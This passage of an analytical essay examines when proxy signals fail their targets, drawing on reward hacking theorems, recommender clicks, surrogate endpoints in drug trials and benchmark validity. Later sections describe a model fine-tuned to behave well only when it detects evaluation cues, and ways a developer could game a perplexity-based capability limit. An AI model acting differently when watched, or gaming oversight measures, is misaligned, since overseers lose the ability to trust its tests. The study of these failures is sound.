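The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether another is. A second version assumes that the proxy generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups. Reward models are useful because they generalise to cases that nobody has judged, and how far they do so is an empirical question that neither version settles. The case for catastrophe is therefore strongest for an extremely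 capable agent in unfamiliar situations, where the proxy generalises least reliably.

Weaker optimisation can make the same proxy useful. Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. Under a mild condition, however small a positive amount of information is allowed, there is a proxy within that limit that does better than the uninformed agent when optimised to a suitable level. The law guarantees that such a level exists but doesn't give developers a way to find it.

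### One error under different assumptions

These results can look contradictory, but they make different assumptions about the available policies, the amount of optimisation and what the proxy gets wrong.

| Result | Available policies | Optimisation | Fault in the proxy | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell | Any route through affordable states | Complete | Omits valued attributes that compete for resources | Omitted attributes fall to their floors if the system settles |
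| Skalse and colleagues | A set containing an open set | Any amount | Ranks some policies differently | Some increase in the proxy lowers the true reward |
| Skalse and colleagues, corrected | A finite set, with visit counts not all on one line | Any amount | Ranks some policies differently | At least one such proxy is safe |
| Shang and colleagues | Probabilities over a fixed set of answers | Policy gradient from a given start | Scores some answers wrongly | Harm depends on the starting probabilities |
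| Marklund and colleagues | Everything a fully informed agent can do | Complete | Contains too little information about the true reward | Catastrophe on average |

Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to one string of gibberish, which a chatbot produces once in a trillion answers before training. This error makes the reward model hackable, because the chatbot could raise its score by giving that answer more often. The error would have almost no effect in a short training run, but if training continued until the score reached its maximum, the chatbot would produce only that string. If the developers used the reward model to pick the best of ten answers from the original chatbot, the string would almost never be among them.

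However, limiting optimisation isn't always enough. The recommender that stopped showing its viewer's favourite category did worse than chance, even though it only averaged clicks and sorted the results.

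## Whether a learner can discover its own gap

Zobel and colleagues claim more than that a recommender can fail. They write that the failure is "undiscoverable (by automatic means) when it occurs". If so, no monitoring software could warn a film service that it had misread a viewer. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A learner computes everything, including any warning about its own performance, from the signals it receives.
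2. Two possible worlds give the same signals whatever the learner does, but the learner serves its target well in one and badly in the other.
3. Every computation therefore has the same results in both worlds, and no warning can be right in both.

The argument is valid for the same reason that a spam filter without feedback must do badly in at least one of two worlds. A monitor raises the alarm equally often in both worlds, so its probability of a false alarm in the good world and its probability of missing the failure in the bad world add up to 1. At least one of these probabilities is therefore one half or more, and no monitor can have a lower error rate than a coin toss in both worlds. McCormick (2026) proves the same limit in *Position* for scientific explanations that rest on proxy data.

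A different kind of data can remove the limit. McCormick's example is Gregor Mendel's peas. In the second generation of Mendel's crosses, round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas appear in the ratio 9:3:3:1. Mendel's rule of inheritance predicts this ratio, but so does a theory in which two weighted coins decide each pea's shape and colour, so no number of second-generation peas can distinguish the two theories. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant can, because Mendel's rule then predicts equal numbers of all four kinds, while the coin theory still predicts 9:3:3:1.

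The claim depends little on the word "automatic", because a person who saw only the clicks would be as stuck as a program. A program that could send viewers a questionnaire might not be stuck, so the claim depends mainly on whether the second premise is true of a given service.

### Two viewers with the same clicks

Suppose a viewer named Dora likes only films in category 90. She clicks down each list until she reaches a film she likes, then stops. Elena likes every category except 90. She also clicks down the list, but when she opens a film from category 90, she gets annoyed and closes the app. Any list the service could show would get the same clicks from both women.

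Dora and Elena are a *matched-signal pair*, two cases that give the same signal but differ in the target. The service should always show Dora category 90 and never show it to Elena. If it settles on categories 0 to 19, as it did in the study, every choice is wrong for Dora and right for Elena. The second premise holds exactly here, so a program with access only to clicks can't determine how well the service is doing.

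A program could still find out that something is wrong with the service's signal model, which gives each category a fixed click rate. When the service shows random lists in numerical order, both women click on category 95 whenever 90 is missing and never when 90 is present. The overall click rate for category 95 is about 81%. If clicks on it didn't depend on the rest of the list, the chance of it getting no clicks on ten lists that included category 90 would be below one in ten million. A routine test for this kind of dependence would detect the problem even if no engineer had anticipated a user like Dora.

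The service would have to store whole lists, not just average click rates, and collect them early. Once it shows only categories 0 to 19, Dora and Elena click on everything, as would a viewer who fitted the assumed model perfectly, so the lists no longer distinguish them. With the exploration settings from the study's baseline simulation, about 280 of the first 1,000 lists are random, and about 49 of those contain both category 90 and a later one.

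A learner can tell from the clicks that its assumed signal model is false, but not which of the remaining models is true. The claim that a learner cannot discover the failure is therefore too strong.

### A trial against random lists

An operator who doubts a recommender can show some viewers random lists and compare the results. This trial requires no theory of how people browse, but it works only if the policy that gets more clicks also satisfies people more.

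That requirement holds when the service lacks a category for what the viewer likes, as in the study's second experiment, because she clicks on every film she likes and no others. In the version where the service replaces every film it shows, a random list gets ten clicks on average, and the learner's lists get slightly fewer. With 1,000 lists of each kind, the standard error of the difference is about 0.1 clicks, so the operator would see that the learner had no meaningful advantage over random lists. A service could run this trial automatically.

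The trial wouldn't show why the learner tied with random choice. The result would be the same if the viewer liked half the films in every category for no reason that any label could capture, and then there would be nothing to fix. If some categories hold more films she likes than others, the learner can beat random choice and still have a gap, doing much worse than it would with a language label.

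For Dora, the trial gives the wrong answer. A random list of 20 from 100 categories includes category 90 with probability 0.2. If it doesn't, she clicks on all 20 films. If it does, and the films appear in random order, she stops after 10.5 clicks on average. The expected number of clicks is

$$0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 10.5 = 18.1$$

The learner's lists never satisfy her, but they get 20 clicks, 1.9 more than the random lists. A larger trial only makes the wrong conclusion, that the learner's lists are better, look more certain. Keeping the random lists in numerical order raises their clicks to about 19.7, still fewer than 20.

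| Viewer | Clicks per list, learner | Clicks per list, random | Films she opens and likes, learner | Films she opens and likes, random | Is the trial right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a category the service lacks | About 10 | 10 | About 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Dora (likes only 90) | 20 | 18.1 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| Likes only 5 | 6 | 18.1 | 1 | 0.2 | No |
| Elena (likes all but 90) | 20 | 18.1 | 20 | 17.9 | Yes |

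The viewer who likes only category 5 is the reverse of Dora. The learner finds her a film every time, but the trial makes the learner look far worse than chance.

### Looking for behaviour the model cannot explain

Robotics researchers have tried checks like the one that caught Dora's odd clicks. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, a robot arm learns less from a person's push when none of the goals it can represent explains the push well. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) extends the idea to demonstrations. In experiments with people and a real arm, the check helped the robot recognise input that none of its possible goals explained well.

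The paper acknowledges two limits. A poor fit doesn't show whether the robot lacks the right goal or has the wrong model of how people act. A robot that lacks the right goal may also still explain the input fairly well, and the gap then looks like slight noise.

Ana's case is an extreme example of the second limit. When posters show the language, she clicks on 20% of the films in every genre, as would someone who clicks on one film in five at random. The service would find nothing to explain in her genre averages. If the log records titles, though, the service could again show her some films she ignored. Ana would ignore them all, while a random clicker would click on about a fifth of them and would ignore 20 in a row only about 1% of the time. But this check relies on its own signal model, which assumes that ignoring a film once doesn't make people less likely to click on it later.

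A service could also train several models and see where they disagree. McCormick did this with the peas, using small neural networks to predict the offspring of a round yellow plant and a wrinkled green one. Among the networks with the best test scores, the average disagreement was 0.095 when they had trained only on second-generation plants, and 0.029 when they had also trained on other crosses and were given the cross each plant came from. Such disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is less informative, because any number of models that all treat clicks as approval would agree about Dora.

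A small misfit isn't necessarily reassuring either. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of a person can cause large errors in the reward a learner infers. In its experiments, however, the inferred reward improved steadily as the assumed model came closer to the real behaviour, across several human biases and environments.

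### Several proxies

If one signal might be misleading, a service can collect several and look for what most of them share. In *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) work out when this succeeds. They study explanations of a person's tastes, such as how much the price of the music she buys contributes to a prediction that she prefers jazz. An explanation based on her purchases might give price a large role only because price affects what people buy. A profile written by a language model might instead reflect the tone of her reviews.

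Let θ be the true contribution of one feature and z_k the contribution according to proxy k, after rescaling. Then

$$z_k = \theta + \eta_k$$

where η_k is the contamination, which is zero for a clean proxy. Suppose at most r of the K proxies are contaminated, by any amount and in any direction. If 2r < K, more than half the values equal θ, so their median does too. If 2r ≥ K, no method can recover θ in every case. With four proxies that give 3, 3, 7 and 7, and up to two contaminated, the truth could be either 3 or 7.

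Zhang and colleagues prove the impossibility by comparing two worlds where the features and all the proxies have the same joint distribution but θ differs. Their theorem in effect adds a threshold to the undiscoverability argument.

The rescaling needs outside information. Without it, as long as most proxies are clean, the median of the raw values still shows which features contribute and in which direction, but not how much they contribute.

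A system can also decline to answer. It sets a limit r on the number of contaminated proxies and a tolerance ε for error in the clean ones, then finds every value that lies within ε of at least K − r of the K proxies. Suppose five proxies give 0.28, 0.30, 0.32, 0.90 and −0.50. With r = 2 and ε = 0.05, the possible values run from 0.27 to 0.33, so the contribution is positive. If the range had included zero, the system would have abstained. With r = 1, no value is close enough to four proxies, so r or ε must be too small.

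In simulations with the correct r and ε, the range always contained the true value. It gave a direction for at least 95% of the features that mattered, and that direction was never wrong. When the researchers halved ε, the results in one condition missed the true value 77% of the time, but only 14% of the ranges were empty. So an empty range shows that the declared values are wrong, but a non-empty range doesn't show that they are right.

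The method gave a direction much less often on real data. The researchers took music reviews from Amazon and used three proxies for each person's tastes. One was her later purchases and ratings activity, and the other two were profiles that two language models had written from her earlier history. They compared the results with a model of her still later ratings. Even when they declared that no proxy was contaminated, the method gave a direction at most 1.4% of the time in any genre. Allowing for one contaminated proxy reduced this to at most 0.16%.

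Abstaining was probably the right response. Both language models received the same history, so a bias in it could have distorted two of the three proxies. The standard of comparison was also weak, since its predictions had larger errors than always guessing the average rate.

Agreement among the proxies can't show that most of them are clean. If the film service added mouse hovers and time on the page to its clicks, all three would rise while Dora searched without success, so their median would be wrong too.

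### When the bad proxies disagree

Researchers who estimate the effects of medical treatments have a similar condition. Sicker patients may be more likely both to receive a treatment and to die, and nobody can measure sickness perfectly. Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2023), in *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies*, correct for such a hidden factor using several measurements related to it. A measurement is invalid for this purpose if it also affects the outcome directly. In their linear model, each one satisfies

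$$\Gamma_j = \alpha_j + \delta_j\,\gamma$$

Γ_j is the measurement's coefficient in a regression predicting the outcome, and δ_j is its coefficient in one predicting a separate proxy for the hidden factor, one that the treatment doesn't affect. α_j is the direct effect, which is zero for a valid measurement, and γ is the number needed to remove the hidden factor's influence. Every valid measurement therefore gives the same ratio, Γ_j/δ_j = γ. If fewer than half of the measurements are invalid, the median ratio converges on γ as the sample grows.

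Their exact condition is weaker. Suppose there are p measurements, and the analyst knows that fewer than I are invalid. Then γ is recoverable if and only if all groups of p − I + 1 measurements that agree among themselves also agree with each other. With four measurements and I = 3, the groups are pairs, so ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 2 determine γ, but ratios of 1, 1, 2 and 2 don't.

A minority of good proxies can therefore be enough. If seven measurements give ratios of 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and at most four are invalid, the correct ratio must be 1, because no other value appears three times. The median, 2, is wrong. Zhang and colleagues' method of listing the possible values would also leave only 1. This doesn't contradict their impossibility result, which covers the worst case, where all four bad proxies agree on a value such as 2. A minority is less likely to be enough when the bad proxies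 err in the same direction, as proxies from the same browsing session probably do.

In *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration*, Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues (2026) instead look for proxies that the source of the bias doesn't affect. Their example is county reports of losses from natural disasters, which depend on how well each county collects data. Sensor readings reflect the damage but not how counties collect data, so the method uses them to match counties with similar damage and compares the losses they reported. If one group reported $10 million and its match reported $7 million, their reporting must differ, but the data fit equally well whether the first reported too much or the second too little. In their simulations, Vishnubhatla and colleagues assume that bias only ever raises the reported figure, but they don't assume this for the real disaster data, where poor collection could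 easily lower it.

### A policy known to be bad

Dora and Elena present the same difficulty. The service can detect that they sometimes leave films unclicked, but it can't tell whether that is a good sign. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021) resolve such ambiguities by assuming that one known policy does badly.

Their learner sees a context, takes an action and receives feedback y, such as a gesture or a brain signal. A hidden reward r is 1 if the action succeeded and 0 if it didn't. The learner chooses a policy π together with a decoder ψ, which turns feedback into a guess at the reward. It looks for the pair that makes the decoded reward under π exceed the decoded reward under a bad policy, usually random choice, by as much as possible. If the feedback depends on nothing except the hidden reward, that difference equals

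$$\big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\psi(y)\mid r=1] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(y)\mid r=0]\big)$$

where V is a policy's true success rate. The second factor doesn't depend on π, so a decoder's mistakes affect all policies alike.

The product can be large in two ways. The learner can find the best policy and a correct decoder, which makes both factors positive, or the worst policy and a reversed decoder, which makes both negative. Suppose there are ten actions and one is right in each context, so random choice succeeds 10% of the time. A perfect policy with a perfect decoder scores 0.9, while a policy that always fails, with a perfectly reversed decoder, scores 0.1. With two actions, random choice succeeds half the time and both combinations score 0.5, so the score can't be used to distinguish success from failure.

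In the main experiment, the learner had to name handwritten digits. After a correct answer it saw an image of a one, and after a wrong answer an image of a zero, but nobody told it which meant success. From 60,000 random guesses it learned to name 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for a learner that saw the reward itself.

Xie and colleagues also describe ten environments that show how much the second premise of the undiscoverability argument depends on what the learner examines. In environment 3, a correct answer produces an image of a three and a wrong answer produces an image of another digit, chosen at random. The other environments work the same way with their own digits. Under random guessing, all ten digits are equally common in every environment, so a method that sorts only the feedback images cannot tell the environments apart. The interaction-grounded learner also has the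 contexts and actions, so it can use the fact that only correct answers produce threes in environment 3.

The same method would work for Dora if the service shuffled each page. Suppose the hidden reward is whether a list contains a film she likes, and the feedback is whether she stops before the end. She stops early on 95% of lists that always include category 90, reaching the end only when it comes last, and on 19% of random lists, a difference of 76 points. If the decoder instead treats clicking on everything as success, the best policy is to leave out category 90, but this raises the apparent success rate by only 19 points, from 81% to 100%. The learner would therefore choose to show category 90.

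Elena's feedback is identical, so the learner would show her category 90 on every list too. Random lists succeed 80% of the time for her, so the assumption is false and the learner would end up with the worst possible policy.

The other assumption, that feedback depends only on the hidden reward, can also fail. Xie and colleagues think it reasonable for a smart speaker whose owner has her own words for approval, but not for raw brain signals, in which each reading is related to earlier ones. The assumption would also fail on the film service if the page were in numerical order, because the number of films after category 90 would depend on the rest of the list.

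Later work weakens this assumption but still needs one. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) lets the feedback depend on the action too, but still not on the context. If the context is the viewer, this means that viewers who get the same reward from a film must react to it in the same way. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) drops that requirement for recommenders, where people do react differently. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) seeks guarantees for such cases, which previously had only experimental support, and states that the problem has no solution without further assumptions. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions.

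### Whether the assumption has only moved

A sceptic could object that every remedy replaces one untestable assumption with another, and strictly speaking, this is correct. Whatever signals a remedy uses, someone can construct a new matched pair that those signals can't separate. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't avoid this problem because, as McCormick points out, a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about which world is the real one.

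But the assumptions are not equally hard to check.

| Remedy | Assumption it adds | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Trial against random lists | More clicks mean more satisfaction | Ask some viewers in each group what they liked |
| Showing ignored films again | Ignoring a film doesn't put people off it | Vary how long the service waits before showing it again |
| Median of several proxies | Fewer than half are contaminated | Trace how each proxy arises and compare a sample with the target |
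| Proxy outside the bias | The source of the bias doesn't affect it | Inspect how the sensor works |
| Interaction-grounded learning | Random choice usually fails | Ask viewers about some random lists |
| Interaction-grounded learning | Feedback depends only on the hidden reward | Shuffle the page and look for effects of order |

The operator can largely make some of these assumptions true. For example, shuffling the page removes the effect of numerical order even if no one knows how Dora browses. Other assumptions replace a hard question with an easier one. To interpret clicks directly, the service would need a correct model of each viewer's browsing, whereas interaction-grounded learning mainly requires knowing whether random lists satisfy a viewer less than half the time.

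Asking 25 viewers about one random list each would probably settle that for the typical viewer. If the true rate were 20%, about five would report a film they liked, and the chance of 13 or more doing so would be below one in a thousand. The survey could still miss Elena, and the service would keep interpreting her clicks as the opposite of what they mean until it asked her.

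## Testing the signal against the target

A film service that wants to know whether clicks indicate satisfaction will eventually have to ask some viewers. It doesn't need to ask many, but it matters a lot which ones it asks and when. Medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, because the outcomes they care about, such as survival, can take years to observe.

### Surrogate endpoints

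A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement, such as cholesterol or tumour size, that researchers use in a drug trial instead of measuring how patients feel or how long they live. A trial can rely on cholesterol only if a drug's effect on cholesterol predicts its effect on heart disease, even if cholesterol itself predicts heart disease very well.

The statistician Ross Prentice set out the standard test in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A surrogate is valid for a given treatment and outcome if a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. Researchers usually check this with four conditions, where Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome.

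| Condition | In symbols |
|---|---|
| The treatment affects the surrogate | $P(S \mid Z) \neq P(S)$ |
| The treatment affects the outcome | $P(T \mid Z) \neq P(T)$ |
| The surrogate predicts the outcome | $P(T \mid S) \neq P(T)$ |
| Among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no difference to the outcome | $P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S)$ |

A correlation between a surrogate and an outcome meets only the third condition. Suppose researchers give 1,000 patients a drug for irregular heartbeats and compare them with 1,000 similar patients who don't take it.

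| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug, irregular heartbeat | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| No drug, regular heartbeat | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Drug, irregular heartbeat | 100 | 16 | 16% |
| Drug, regular heartbeat | 900 | 72 | 8% |

The drug reduces the share of patients with irregular heartbeats from 50% to 10%, and these patients die more often than the rest, both with and without the drug. Yet deaths rise from 60 to 88. Statisticians call this a *surrogate paradox*. Someone who knew only the death rates without the drug would have predicted 28 deaths (10% of 100 patients plus 2% of 900). The prediction fails because the drug has a side effect that adds six percentage points to the death rate, whatever a patient's heartbeat. Prentice's last condition rules this out because it requires patients with regular heartbeats to die equally often with and without the drug.

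That condition is hard to establish. A trial can detect a leftover effect but can't prove that there is none, and a small trial will miss all but the largest effects. Checking the condition also requires knowing the drug's true outcome, and once researchers know that, they no longer need the surrogate for that drug. They would like to use it for the next one, which may work differently. Simvastatin lowers cholesterol, and a large trial later found that it also saves lives. Torcetrapib lowered "bad" LDL cholesterol by about a quarter, but *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter et al., 2007) reported 93 deaths among people taking it, compared with 59 in the control group.

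Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000) pool many trials in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments* to estimate how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. This is closer to what a developer of a new drug wants to know, though that relationship might not hold for a drug that works in a new way.

### The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats

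Heart attack survivors who often have extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. Its researchers first tried the drugs on each patient, looking for one that reduced the extra beats by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned the patients who responded to receive either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo.

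*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports the results for two of the drugs after an average of ten months.

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, a minor irregularity, but more than doubled deaths from arrhythmia, which doctors had hoped they would prevent. Counting the extra beats more carefully wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the drugs had suppressed them in every patient in the comparison. The correlation between extra beats and death was real, but it came from patients who weren't taking these drugs.

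### A procedure for learning systems

For a recommender, a new policy is the equivalent of a new drug. Records from before the change may show that people who watch for longer are happier, but they can't show whether the extra watching that the new policy causes makes anyone happier. A test has to include cases that the trained system itself produces:

1. Draw a gold sample from the system's behaviour both before and after training, and measure the target in each case. Include extra cases with very high signals, since training aims for those, and correct for this when calculating averages.
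2. Look for matched-signal pairs in the sample, and look for anything that the cases with good outcomes share and the others lack.
3. Estimate how much the target varies among cases with the same signal. If it varies a lot, the signal is a poor guide to individual cases.
4. Repeat the test after every substantial round of optimisation.

Suppose a service trains its recommender to increase the time people spend watching. The service takes 400 viewings from before training and 400 from after, and asks each viewer whether she was glad she watched.

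| Time watched | Viewings before | Glad | Viewings after | Glad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | 100 | 20 (20%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| 10 to 60 minutes | 150 | 75 (50%) | 100 | 45 (45%) |
| Over 60 minutes | 150 | 120 (80%) | 260 | 130 (50%) |
| All | 400 | 215 (54%) | 400 | 183 (46%) |

If the percentages from before training had held, 266 viewers (67%) would have been glad after training. The actual number was 183, fewer than before training. Almost all of the shortfall comes from the longest viewings, where the share of glad viewers fell from 80% to 50%. That drop is more than six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

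Checking only for a correlation would have missed the problem, because people who watch for longer are still more likely to be glad after training. But differences between the three time bands now account for only 3% of the variance in viewers' answers, down from about 22% before training.

The longest viewings after training include 130 glad viewers and 130 others, and any glad viewer forms a matched-signal pair with any of the others. Engineers who compare some of these pairs might notice that the service often started the next episode automatically. Suppose viewers chose every episode themselves in 120 of the 260 long viewings, and 95 of those viewers (79%) were glad, compared with 35 (25%) in the other 140. The service could then count only the episodes that people choose to start. It would have to test the new signal too, because the recommender would start optimizing for it.

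Not every matched pair reveals a gap, because one viewer may be glad and another not for reasons no signal could capture, or the same viewer might answer differently the next day. Asking some people twice would help estimate how much of the variation is noise. The sample can also be skewed if annoyed viewers don't answer the survey. If engineers use the gold sample to train the recommender, they need to keep some of it out of training, or the test will measure how well the system learned those particular answers.

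A trial against random lists needs a gold sample too, since clicks alone gave the wrong answer for Dora.

### Cost in place of need

Sometimes an organisation already has a gold sample in its records. US health systems have used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra-care programmes for people with complex needs. It predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used the scores and medical records of about 50,000 patients at one hospital to compare Black and White patients who had the same score.

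At a given score, Black and White patients went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm was good at predicting its label, cost. But the Black patients were sicker. At the score that automatically qualified people for the programme, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8 for White patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had less access to care. This is the same kind of error as ranking documentaries against thrillers by clicks when satisfied documentary viewers are less likely to click than satisfied thriller viewers.

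Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models that differed only in their label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of health and cost. Across the manufacturer's national data, this version reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at equal scores by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758.

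The experiment shows that the main problem was the signal and not a missing feature, because the inputs already contained enough information to give a very different ranking. Chronic conditions are still a proxy for need, since they appear in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed them. If Black patients see doctors less often, the true difference in health could be larger than the researchers found.

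### What benchmarks measure

AI developers usually compare language models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People treat the score as evidence of something broader, such as reasoning ability. Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if it measures the concept its users have in mind.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many claimed to measure concepts that had no agreed definition, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. About a quarter used tasks that were convenient to collect, such as questions from existing exams. Using such tasks can change what a benchmark measures. For example, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model that does well on it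 may still fail when the numbers are large.

Errors in the questions also limit what a score can measure. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that around 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% through knowledge alone. Two models that score close to that limit could differ greatly in what they know.

Tasks can also be sound but unlike the work that people care about. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, measuring length by the time the task takes a person. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that these tasks are unrealistic, and METR itself lists several differences from real work. Software can score every task automatically, no task involves working with other agents, and mistakes are penalized in very few. Witkin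 concludes that the results provide almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers.

That seems too strong. If realistic conditions made every model's work harder to a similar degree, the benchmark would overstate what the models could do but still rank them correctly. Researchers could settle whether this is so with a gold sample, by giving several models real assignments, asking the people who needed the work whether they could use it, and comparing the models whose benchmark results are equal.

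### What behavioural tests can establish

Safety tests have a harder target, because developers want to know how a model would behave in situations that nobody has tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, treats this as a question of whether the target is recoverable. The central theorem makes three assumptions:

- Testers observe the model in only a finite set of situations.
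- A model's behaviour may depend on cues that correlate with being tested.
- Two possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

Every possible test result is then equally likely for both models, so the test can't tell which one the developers have.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which stipulates a matched-signal pair. It would follow even if neither model could recognise a test. Cues matter because, without them, testing the model on a random sample of real conversations would be a good remedy. If the model misbehaves in none of 3,000 such conversations and can't tell tests from real use, developers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about one real conversation in 1,000. If it can tell them apart, developers may learn nothing about real use from the result.

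Santos-Grueiro also limits how much difference a weak cue can make. Let V be the greatest difference in the probability of any behaviour between testing and real use, and let I be the mutual information between the cue and whether the model is being tested. If a case is equally likely to be a test or real use, then

$$V \leq \sqrt{2I}$$

Suppose a certain phrase appears in 55% of tests and 45% of real conversations. Then I is about 0.005 nats, and V can be at most 10 percentage points. A model that misbehaved exactly when the phrase was missing would reach this limit, because it would misbehave in 45% of tests and 55% of real conversations. Making tests more like real use therefore helps, even if some cues remain.

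Santos-Grueiro showed that such a model can exist by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, using only ordinary supervised training, to comply when a prompt explicitly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently in equivalent contexts without the signal. The experiment doesn't show how often developers produce such a model by accident.

Behavioural tests are still useful for finding failures and measuring how a model acts under the tested conditions. Telling apart two models that pass in the same way requires other evidence, such as a probe of their internal representations.

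### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 the leading AI companies began a public argument about a proxy for capability. Language models first go through *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). The usual measure of success is the loss, or log-perplexity:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i$$

Here p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.76 is equivalent to always choosing between about 2.1 equally likely tokens.

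In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that perplexity tracks general intelligence better than benchmarks do, because models soon outgrow any particular benchmark. On a held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve important open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

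Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss does not account for the second stage of training, in which reinforcement learning teaches a model to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures, which compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

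| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, roughly 0.90, but scores at that loss range over 22 points. Loss also ranks GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. A safety limit needs the upper bound because it is meant to guarantee that models aren't too capable.

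OpenAI had already acknowledged that loss misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. It defends the measure by arguing that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and later training brings them out. If the target is what a developer could eventually get from a pretrained model, GPT-4o and o1 may hardly differ, and GPT-4.5 may have had more potential than either. But the models that people use have been through both stages. thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later training.

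Another possible target is how hard a model is to monitor. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, reports Kaplan's concession that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Loss might be a better guide to this difficulty than the capability score. Checking would require a separate gold sample, with direct measurements of how often monitors catch misbehaviour in models with different losses.

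Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies could respond to a limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. It could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the gaming objection with a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A less obvious trick would be to mix 10% uniform guessing into a model's predictions. This could raise the loss by up to about 0.105, enough to make a model with a loss of 0.80 look almost like GPT-4, without changing which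 tokens it assigns the highest probability.

Pachocki's evidence comes from years in which researchers were trying to lower the loss, so they had no reason to use such tricks. A limit would reverse their incentive. The historical relationship between loss and capability may therefore not hold under a limit, just as the relationship between extra heartbeats and death did not hold once patients took the drugs.

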